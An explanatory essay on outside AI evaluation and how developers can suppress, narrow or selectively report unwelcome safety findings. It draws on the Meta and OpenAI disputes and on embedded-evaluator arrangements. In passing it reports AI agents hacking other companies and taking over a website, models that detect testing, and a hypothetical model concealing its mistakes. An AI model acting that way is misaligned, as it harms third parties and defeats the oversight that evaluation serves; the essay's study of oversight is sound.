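# Third-Party AI Evaluation and the Suppression or Selective Reporting of Findings

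## How a finding travels from a test to a decision, and where it can be lost

In third-party AI evaluation, an organisation outside an AI company tests that company's models or examines its safety practices. The companies that build and train advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called developers. They also run many tests on their own products, so their leaders can withhold a result they dislike, report only part of it, or read it and change nothing. Outside evaluation is often proposed as a remedy.

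The proposal gained support quickly in autumn 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies. On 12 September the firm's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). At the end of that month, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document of voluntary pledges, including one to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

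Developers often choose their outside evaluators and sometimes pay them. They also decide what the evaluators see, and may hold rights over what the evaluators publish. So an outside evaluator might make an unwelcome finding harder to lose, or might only change where it is lost.

### Tests, system cards and risk reports

In an evaluation, researchers give a model questions or staged scenarios and analyse how it responds. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. A third kind examines the developer's safety procedures instead of the model. The developer can then use the results to decide what to do. If a model is very good at hacking, the developer can make it refuse hacking requests from the general public. If it misbehaves, the developer can disclose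 the behaviour or postpone the release. According to WFAE, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a loop of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model.

Evaluators themselves admit that the science is weak. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in the same piece that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the setting of the test. Evaluators also worry that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. An uncertain result is easy to leave out in good conscience, so when a manager drops one from a report, an outsider will struggle to tell whether the manager is hiding something or doing quality control.

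Results reach the public through two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards, but may give little detail on how the testers reached their results. A risk report is a written argument about how much danger the developer's models pose. An outsider can contribute to a system card by running a test, but contributing to a risk report requires checking the developer's reasoning.

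Writing on LessWrong, Buck of Redwood Research distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and finds it odd that much of the literature on AI auditing runs them together. The evaluator METR generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck suspects that, in the period of greatest danger, only a small part of the relevant facts should come from third parties, with the developer reporting the rest. If that is right, the reviewer of a risk report will rely mostly on facts from the developer, and even a careful reviewer may not notice that the developer never ran a particular test.

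### Who does the testing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, sorts evaluations by who carries them out. Developers carry out first-party evaluations, their contractors carry out second-party evaluations, and people outside both groups carry out third-party evaluations. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the weakness of first-party evaluation at a 2024 workshop: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). The report lists broad participation as one advantage of third-party evaluation. The advantage most relevant to suppression is independence, which the report ties to "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers".

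By that standard, few of the organisations that test unreleased models are pure third parties. Anyone can try a model once it is on sale, although terms of service often forbid safety research. Before release, evaluators need access from the developer, which can attach conditions. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the Stanford HAI workshop that her company recruited experts to attack its models and find new risks, arranged assessments by specialist bodies such as government AI safety institutes, and supported independent research. The recruited experts are close to contractors. The specialist bodies depend on OpenAI for access, but people commonly call them third parties too. That looser usage is the relevant one here because these are the organisations that developers have promised to let in.

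These evaluators differ in legal form and in the risks they study. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Redwood Research and SecureBio are nonprofits. METR, which is funded by donations, and Redwood both work on the risk of humans losing control of AI, and in 2026 OpenAI let both examine internal records of its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face. SecureBio evaluates what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer does not share. It used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and would also build products for monitoring AI agents.

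Faculty is a commercial AI firm based in London. The consulting group Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March and has since agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation (Accenture, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

### The five stages

Suppose a model sometimes conceals its mistakes from the person using it. That fact has to pass through five stages before it can affect a decision.

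1. **Someone asks the question.** A tester has to put concealment on the list of things to look for, and whoever approves the list has to leave it there.
2. **Someone sees the evidence.** The tester needs the right version of the model, enough time with it, and perhaps the internal logs.
3. **Someone writes the finding down.** The draft has to state that the model hides mistakes, and not that "some variation in reporting" occurred.
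4. **Someone publishes it.** The text has to reach people outside the room, such as regulators, customers or the public, in time to be of use to them.
5. **Someone acts on it.** The developer fixes the model, adds a safeguard or delays the release.

People tend to use "suppression" for a loss at any of these points, which makes arguments about outside evaluators hard to follow. In the narrower sense, suppression happens between the written finding and its readers, when somebody who has the result blocks it, delays it or cuts it out. Selective reporting also happens at publication. The developer publishes its favourable results and leaves out the others, so every sentence it prints can be true while the whole misleads, and no single document will reveal this. Ignoring a finding is a failure at the point of action, when everyone can read the finding but the release goes ahead unchanged.

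Findings lost at the question or evidence stage have no common name, and these losses may be the hardest to catch. A suppressed report can leak, but if nobody ran the test, there is no report, and the developer can truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

### An invented calculation

To illustrate what is at stake in the choice between these stages, suppose that an unwelcome finding has a 0.8 chance of passing each stage, given that it passed the one before. This figure is made up, because nobody has measured the real chances, which would differ from stage to stage.

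| Arrangement | Calculation | Unwelcome findings acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage passes 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | about 33% |
| One stage becomes certain | 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | about 41% |
| One stage becomes certain, another falls to 0.64 | 1 × 0.64 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | about 33% |

Five fairly open gates together still lose two-thirds of the bad news. Suppose an outside evaluator wins an unconditional right to publish. Publication becomes certain, and the share of bad news that gets through all five gates rises to 41%. But the developer knows about this right and responds by giving the evaluator a narrower list of questions. If that lowers the chance that anyone asks the awkward question from 0.8 to 0.64, the share falls back to where it started. The loss has moved to an earlier gate without shrinking, and anyone who looks only at publication will think things have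 improved.

The break-even point is 0.64, or 0.8 times 0.8. The evaluator has done some good if the weakened stage stays above that value, and net harm if it falls below. Whether outside evaluation reduces the problem or moves it therefore depends on how much the evaluator raises a finding's chance of passing one stage, and how much the developer lowers its chance at another in response.

Selective reporting appears in the same arithmetic if welcome findings are more likely than unwelcome ones to survive each stage. If their chance is 0.95 per stage, 81% of them reach publication, compared with 41% of unwelcome findings. A developer with equal numbers of both would then publish about two welcome findings for every unwelcome one.

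The table understates the value of outside evaluators because it shows a single route from test to decision, and an outsider who runs separate tests opens a second. If each route delivers 33% of unwelcome findings and the two fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that a given finding gets through on at least one rises to about 55%. The gain is smaller if the developer controls the gates on both routes, because the same finding will then tend to get stuck on both.

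### Research on children's safety at Meta

The calculation matters only if unwelcome findings have trouble getting through companies. Two disputes from late 2025 suggest that they do, though the companies deny it in both cases.

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research, including work on children who use its virtual-reality headsets. The Washington Post first published the claims. Two of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified before a Senate subcommittee, as AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) and Reuters's Jody Godoy reported. The case concerns headsets, not AI models, but the two describe losses at all five stages.

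Some losses came at the very start, when topics and questions were being chosen. In written answers to senators, Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, states that lawyers rejected topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", including the kinds of harm children encountered in virtual reality. She says Meta's lawyers never let her do research with under-13s, even while the company was preparing to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10, so she read public app reviews instead. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, describes a study in which 44% of headset users reported some harm within three weeks. He alleges that Meta then removed questions about psychological and emotional harm because it did not want the data.

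The best-known allegation concerns the written finding. During an interview in Germany, a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother through the headsets. *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (Serino, 2025) reports that Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report omitted the boy's specific allegations. Internal research is circulated rather than published, and Savage claims that lawyers also controlled who received it. On the question of action, Sattizahn recalls that product teams at Facebook Marketplace, where he had worked earlier, rejected simple safety changes because they feared reducing users' activity.

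Meta rejects all of these claims. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever called them a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She added that since early 2022 Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta whistleblowers claim company buried information on child safety* (2025). In replies that Savage quotes and disputes, the company also said that lawyers never edit results and that any deletion in Germany would have been to comply with privacy law, which restricts data collected from under-13s without a parent's consent. Savage answers that the interviewee was the boys' mother and that she had consented.

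Meta and the researchers dispute whether lawyers edited findings. The researchers gave Congress documents to support their side, and Meta says they picked those documents to mislead. The figure of 180 studies does little for Meta's case, even if it is exactly right, because it counts approvals. Savage points to Project Horton, her proposed study of ways to establish users' ages, which was approved but never ran. (Meta says it was already building parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates.) A study that does run can still lose its worst result before the final draft. Savage, who had watched the process from inside, told senators to look instead at what researchers asked and of whom, how frankly they could report, which staff learned of the results, and whether anyone did anything meaningful about them. These points are close to the list of five stages.

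### Economic research at OpenAI

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the company had grown more guarded about publishing unflattering work by its economic research team, such as work on the jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two team members had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). The team's head, Aaron Chatterji, answered to the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, a specialist in damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

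OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Its spokesman Rob Friedlander said that the company had expanded its economic research since it hired Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that he did not want to avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, and so has to take responsibility for outcomes. His argument can be read as a call to fix problems as well as describe them, or as a reason to publish less about them.

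eWeek and Gizmodo both draw on WIRED's reporting, so their agreement does not amount to separate confirmation, and neither identifies a particular study that OpenAI held back. The allegation is mostly one of selective reporting, which is hard to prove from a single case. The team did publish a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That number may well be sound. The complaint is about what should have stood next to it.

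An earlier account from a named source gives the story some support. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, left in October 2024, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He was describing layers of review rather than a cover-up, but enough review can keep a finding from being published even if no one decides to suppress it. Cunningham has since gone to work for METR.

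## The view that outside evaluators make suppression harder

The employees who objected at Meta and OpenAI could argue with managers, resign or talk to reporters, but the companies kept the data and decided what to release. Supporters of outside evaluation want people outside the company to have the findings too.

The most prominent supporter of this view is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). As a first step, he proposed that each leading developer give a team of embedded evaluators permanent access close to an employee's. The team would verify that the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models.

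Amodei's case for embedded evaluators rests partly on selective reporting. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) treats that line as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. Embedded evaluators could "check at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, Amodei said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to Ball, Amodei promised them desks, badges, laptops and a contract that lets them publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

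Altman promised to match Anthropic, and OpenAI set out its own position later in September. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI holds that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also holds that assessors should control their findings and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

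OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the company's first four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI argued that their public reports would give people "a clearer view of how labs are evaluating and managing those risks", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Several safety researchers replied that the access fell far short of Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

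### What changes when an outsider knows

Suppose a developer's own researcher discovers, a week before launch, that the model from the earlier example sometimes conceals its mistakes. Her manager says the result needs more work, the draft goes no further, and nobody outside the company has any reason to think something is missing. Now suppose an embedded evaluator has also seen the result.

A company cannot erase a finding by deleting its own copy if an outside evaluator also has it. An order to delete a recording, like the one Sattizahn alleges at Meta, achieves much less if a second organisation has heard the recording. But the evaluator may have little to keep. In a pilot at OpenAI last summer, researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked on devices that OpenAI issued and that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system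 in pilot review*. The researchers left with only what they remembered and what OpenAI had agreed they could write.

An outside evaluator also has less to lose from a delayed launch. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, so an employee who holds stock has a personal interest in the product going out on time. An evaluator at the donation-funded METR has no such stake and would suffer professionally for missing a danger. This argument applies much better to some evaluators than to others. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

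Suppressing an outside evaluator's finding takes a deliberate act. Inside a company, a manager can suppress a result simply by leaving an email unanswered or putting the study off until next quarter. With an outsider, he has to demand that the finding be removed, invoke a contract clause or end the engagement. Each of these creates a record and a witness with no duty of loyalty to him, and other people may notice when an evaluation team leaves early.

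Employees who share an outside evaluator's worry gain an ally. A researcher whose manager has told her she is overreacting can point to an independent team that reached the same conclusion. Employees also help evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the public radio reporters that employees "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI's terms weaken this part of the mechanism considerably. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, but if such an employee contacts the Apollo team, the team must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Staff have also recently seen OpenAI fire three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI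 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sees a possible chilling effect whether or not the firings were justified. An employee who thinks she might be fired for talking to evaluators will probably not tell them what she knows.

The last part of the mechanism is deterrence. Leaders who expect an outsider to read their records may behave better while creating them, before anyone has found anything. As a hypothetical example, suppose publishing an unwelcome finding does a developer 10 units of harm through delay and embarrassment, while getting caught burying it does 100. Burying the finding is then better for the company if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If that chance is 5% without an outside evaluator, the expected harm from burying is 5 units, and a leader who considers only the company's interests will bury the finding. If an evaluator raises the chance to 20%, the expected harm rises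 to 20 units, and the same leader will publish without having become more honest.

Deterrence may be the largest of these effects, but it is also the hardest to observe, because an evaluator who deters suppression leaves no suppressed findings to point to.

One incident from the summer gives the general idea some support. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, and company officials kept quiet about it. Ball says the public found out only because independent researchers came across the site. Outsiders can therefore reveal what a developer does not disclose. But the researchers in her account were not invited assessors, so the episode supports the idea more strongly for outsiders who are free to talk than for those under contract.

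### Why a developer would agree to this

According to Amodei, a company has reason to hire evaluators who might report against it because developers need to believe one another. He wants them to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and he thinks those talks will go better if permanent evaluators can verify what each company does. A developer that slows down alone loses ground, and one that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to keep its own commitments. He calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any such commitment verifiable.

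The argument also has a commercial version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the claim being true, but Altman's pledge did follow Anthropic's almost at once.

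Both motives give a company a reason to use visible evaluators, but less clearly a reason to let them speak freely, because the company can get much of the credit when it announces the programme, long before anyone has written a report.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cites a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a large bank alongside its employees. An examiner who is there every week sees how the bank actually manages its loans and can compare that with what its executives say in formal reports. A bank can prepare for an annual visit, but it will struggle to hide its usual practices from an examiner who is there all year.

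Anthropic had given a six-person METR team access close to an employee's, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this compares poorly with how large banks are examined. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading and to miss some things that matter. Anthropic could answer that objection by letting in more people.

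More people would not give AI evaluators the legal standing of bank examiners. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away, because the law entitles them to see its records. AI evaluators need the company's invitation. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff they talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack at first had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their findings, which counts in favour of evaluation by invitation, but bank examiners would not have had to wait to be invited.

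The comparison with bank examiners also breaks down over secrecy. Examiners publish very little about individual banks, and their ratings are confidential. This can still work because examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to change. Embedded AI evaluators have no such agency behind them, so publication is almost their only means of pressure.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Amodei called in an earlier essay for a system modeled on aircraft inspection, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. In November he included embedded evaluators in his list of principles for legislation, but until a legislature acts, evaluators have only the rights their contracts give them.

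### An evaluator who knows and cannot tell

The weakest premise in this argument is that outside evaluators can publish what they find. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei had promised the opposite. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said the description was inaccurate for some of its discussions, and it now gives different evaluators different publication rights. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text of reports and only redacts confidential information.

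Developers have reason to worry that an evaluator who has watched them train their models could carry their methods to a rival. But a secret method can also be the source of a danger. If a training technique teaches a model to conceal its mistakes, an evaluator cannot fully explain the problem without describing the technique, and the developer can remove the explanation in good faith.

The summer pilot shows how little may reach the public. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive parts of that summary. According to CNA, they also could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, though they expected more openness in future evaluations.

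An evaluator who has promised to stay silent still does some good, because the developer learns about the faults and can fix them. OpenAI says that it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards. But the case for outside evaluators has to hold for a leader who would rather not hear about faults, not just for one who would fix them, and a silent evaluator gives him little to fear. In the invented numbers above, the chance of exposure drops back towards 5%, and suppressing the findings is again the better choice for him.

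### The right to say that something is missing

Supporters of this view reply that an evaluator who cannot publish a finding can at least tell readers that something is missing. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce likewise sets out in advance the conditions its staff will work under.

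Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment.

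In a hypothetical case, an engineer mentions over lunch that the system watching for misbehaviour was switched off for a week. Apollo finds no record of this, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Readers will not learn about that week, but they can learn that Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm something about monitoring, that OpenAI refused, and that Apollo is less confident as a result. A journalist or a senator then knows roughly what to ask.

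Such a notice is less informative the more often reports carry one for innocent reasons. Suppose that 10 in every 100 reports have lost a passage because it was damaging, and that evaluators disclose every redaction. If trade secrets cause redactions in only 9 of the other 90, the chance that a report with a notice has lost something damaging is 10 in 19, or about 53%. If trade secrets cause redactions in 72 of the 90, the chance is 10 in 82, or about 12%, barely above the 10% for all reports. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a bare "some material has been removed" is of little use in an industry where almost everything is confidential. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is much more useful. OpenAI's statement to Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions covers only the bare notice.

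Even with a full explanation, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement about evidence they cannot see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outside verification is valuable but worries that the industry has turned to it too soon. An accountant can certify a set of accounts because there are settled rules for what accounts should contain. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to call true or false. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same evidence, and outside researchers could not judge between them unless the developer let the researchers see it.

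## The view that outside evaluators only move the problem

Even an evaluator with perfect tests would need the developer to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who complained in 2024 that companies grade themselves, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access, but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a ...". As long as there are no agreed standards, developers control the access that evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what the evaluators report.

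Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worries more about money. In an interview with CNBC (2026), he asked who would pay for the evaluators' work and what would happen to an auditor who published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Kevin Werbach, faculty director of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same outlet that the evaluation sector is "not robust enough right now". METR, one of the most prominent evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

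Chowdhury supports outside evaluation. In her 2024 speech, she argued that third parties can assess models more deeply and independently than developers can, and she called for laws to protect them, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Venkatasubramanian wants evaluators to be independent, "financially and otherwise". Both object to evaluators who work on terms set by the developer.

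### Substitution

A leader can bury an employee's finding by overruling her, but he can't overrule an outside evaluator. He still doesn't want the finding to come out, though, and he still sets most of the conditions under which the evaluator works, so he can try to suppress it in other ways.

| What the leader does | Stage affected | What the public might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a milder evaluator | Asking the question; writing the finding down | Who got the job, but not who was passed over |
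| Narrows the question | Asking the question | The agreed scope, if the evaluator discloses it |
| Delays or shortens access | Seeing the evidence | The number of days, if the evaluator discloses it |
| Cuts the report | Publishing the finding | A notice of redaction, if the contract allows one |
| Declines to renew | Asking and writing, in the next evaluation and perhaps already in this one | An absence next time, which could have innocent causes |

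The table has no row for acting on the finding because the leader needs no substitute there. He can ignore an evaluator's result just as he could ignore an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

Developers already have the means to do most of these things. Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025)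 that an assessor can come to rely on regular contracts from a single company, which makes non-renewal a serious threat.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model Astra before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four days, according to its own disclosure, which NPR reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says evaluators work in such a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

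Unwelcome findings can get lost even when nobody intends to hide them. A company in a hurry to launch will give its evaluators less time even if it has nothing to hide, and a manager who picks the evaluator he finds most reasonable to deal with may sincerely think he is picking the best one.

Evaluators can face this pressure even when they aren't paid. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack. Yet according to Reuters, METR and Redwood told readers that they had worried about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stand by their findings, and they say that OpenAI's feedback on structure, emphasis and tone removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Still, the evaluators themselves have given a very clear description of Chowdhury's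 "cost".

The substitution argument also explains why sceptics are unimpressed by any single concession. In the invented example from earlier, an unwelcome finding does a developer 10 units of harm if it comes out. Suppose that cutting the report would do the leader 8 units of harm through quarrels and suspicion, choosing a milder evaluator would do 3, and narrowing the question would do 1. He therefore narrows the question. If the contract forbids cuts to the report, nothing changes, because he would not have cut it anyway. If the contract also forbids narrowing the question, he chooses a milder evaluator. The finding comes out only when every remaining way to suppress it would do him more than 10 units of harm.

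But narrowing an evaluator's question is harder than cutting a damaging passage from a report. A leader can cut the passage once he has read it, but to narrow the question he has to guess, perhaps months ahead, where the damaging findings would be. He can only steer an evaluator away from weaknesses he already knows about, and the summer's incidents seem to have surprised OpenAI. So a lot depends on how open the evaluator's brief is. In one of its two new assessments at OpenAI, METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed, and Infobae reports that METR has room to decide what to investigate and how. That brief would be hard to narrow in advance without abandoning it.

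### False assurance

Some sceptics make a stronger claim, which is that outside evaluation can leave the public worse off than no evaluation at all. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the basic case. A developer hires a firm, the firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and customers "might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system". (Avani Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she has something to gain if buyers come to distrust everyone else's.)

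METR's assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shows how easily this could happen, even with a careful evaluator. METR looked at whether the model could speed up AI research and development. According to Tom's Guide, METR stated that its summary did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour follows the goals and limits its developer intended. Someone who hasn't read the summary and hears only that METR has looked at Opus 5.5 may well assume that METR thinks the model is safe.

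An evaluation can also leave out the part that matters most. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A clean result would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned about the incident from it.

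A narrow review can do net harm if buyers mistake it for a general clearance. Suppose 100 hospitals are considering a model with a 20% chance of a serious flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of four areas. Without a review, 60 of them would buy it, and on average 12 would end up with a flawed model. Now suppose an evaluator examines one area and would catch any flaw there, which the developer would fix, lowering the chance of a flaw to 15%. If all 100 hospitals then buy the model because they think all of it has been cleared, an average of 15 would end up with a flawed model, even though the model is safer than before.

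That result occurs only if readers ignore the scope of the review and enough of them were cautious to begin with. If the 40 cautious hospitals had noticed that three areas remained unchecked and stayed away, the average would have fallen to 9. In this example, the review does net harm only if more than 25 of the 100 hospitals would have held back without it.

There is decent reason to believe the first condition. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* says people commonly draw overly broad conclusions from narrow test results, for example that a model which solves Olympiad problems reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Even careful readers may lack the information they need to interpret a result. Manheim complains in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that the purpose and scope of evaluations are often implicit or unclear, and that evaluators sometimes don't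 report which version of a model they tested.

The second condition seems less likely to hold, at least for customers. Developers sold their models to a great many people before any outside evaluator worked in their offices, so most buyers evidently don't wait for a clearance. But false assurance does harm if a legislator or regulator would have demanded stricter safeguards and relents because an outside firm has worked inside the company.

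Developers also have their own uses for an evaluator's report. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* describes audits as "something that people can point to" when others ask whether a company is managing its risks. OpenAI presented its November assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and announced them in the same week that California sued it over a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro. A company in that position would have an obvious reason to cite a favourable report in court. The timing proves little, though, because the assessors had not yet reported anything and the announcement is not a legal defence.

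Readers' caution could make no difference if the law rewards developers for being certified. Under some proposals, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify developers, and certified developers would get partial protection from lawsuits. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that these bodies would do the minimum the government required while competing on speed and cost, much as credit rating agencies once competed for banks' business. If he is right, someone harmed by a badly checked model would have a weaker claim in court even if nobody had believed the certificate. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed such a proposal, shares the fear that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff", as he told CNBC, but he thinks government oversight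 would prevent this. Scholl replies that the government had certified the rating agencies too.

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of outside evaluation can accept most of the table and still argue that moving the problem is an improvement, because more people can then see it. If an internal biology team at OpenAI had four days for a job that needed 20, nobody outside the company would normally find out. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days, so journalists could ask why, and a loss is easier to fight when people know its size than when they have to guess.

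This reply works better for some rows of the table than for others. Evaluators can disclose their scope and their days of access, but not what a stricter competitor would have found if the developer had hired it. Visibility therefore does least to discourage developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, and they make that choice before any of the other acts in the table occur.

A second reply is that no evaluator with full access and no need of anyone's goodwill is available this year, though sceptics tend to measure outside evaluators against one. Holz describes the actual alternative in *Who checks what AI can do?* After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, people outside the labs had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That is slightly too strong, since independent researchers did come across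 the German website that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Manheim thinks that policymakers who dismiss flawed evaluations will usually end up with no evidence at all. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who admits that transparency in the field is poor, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

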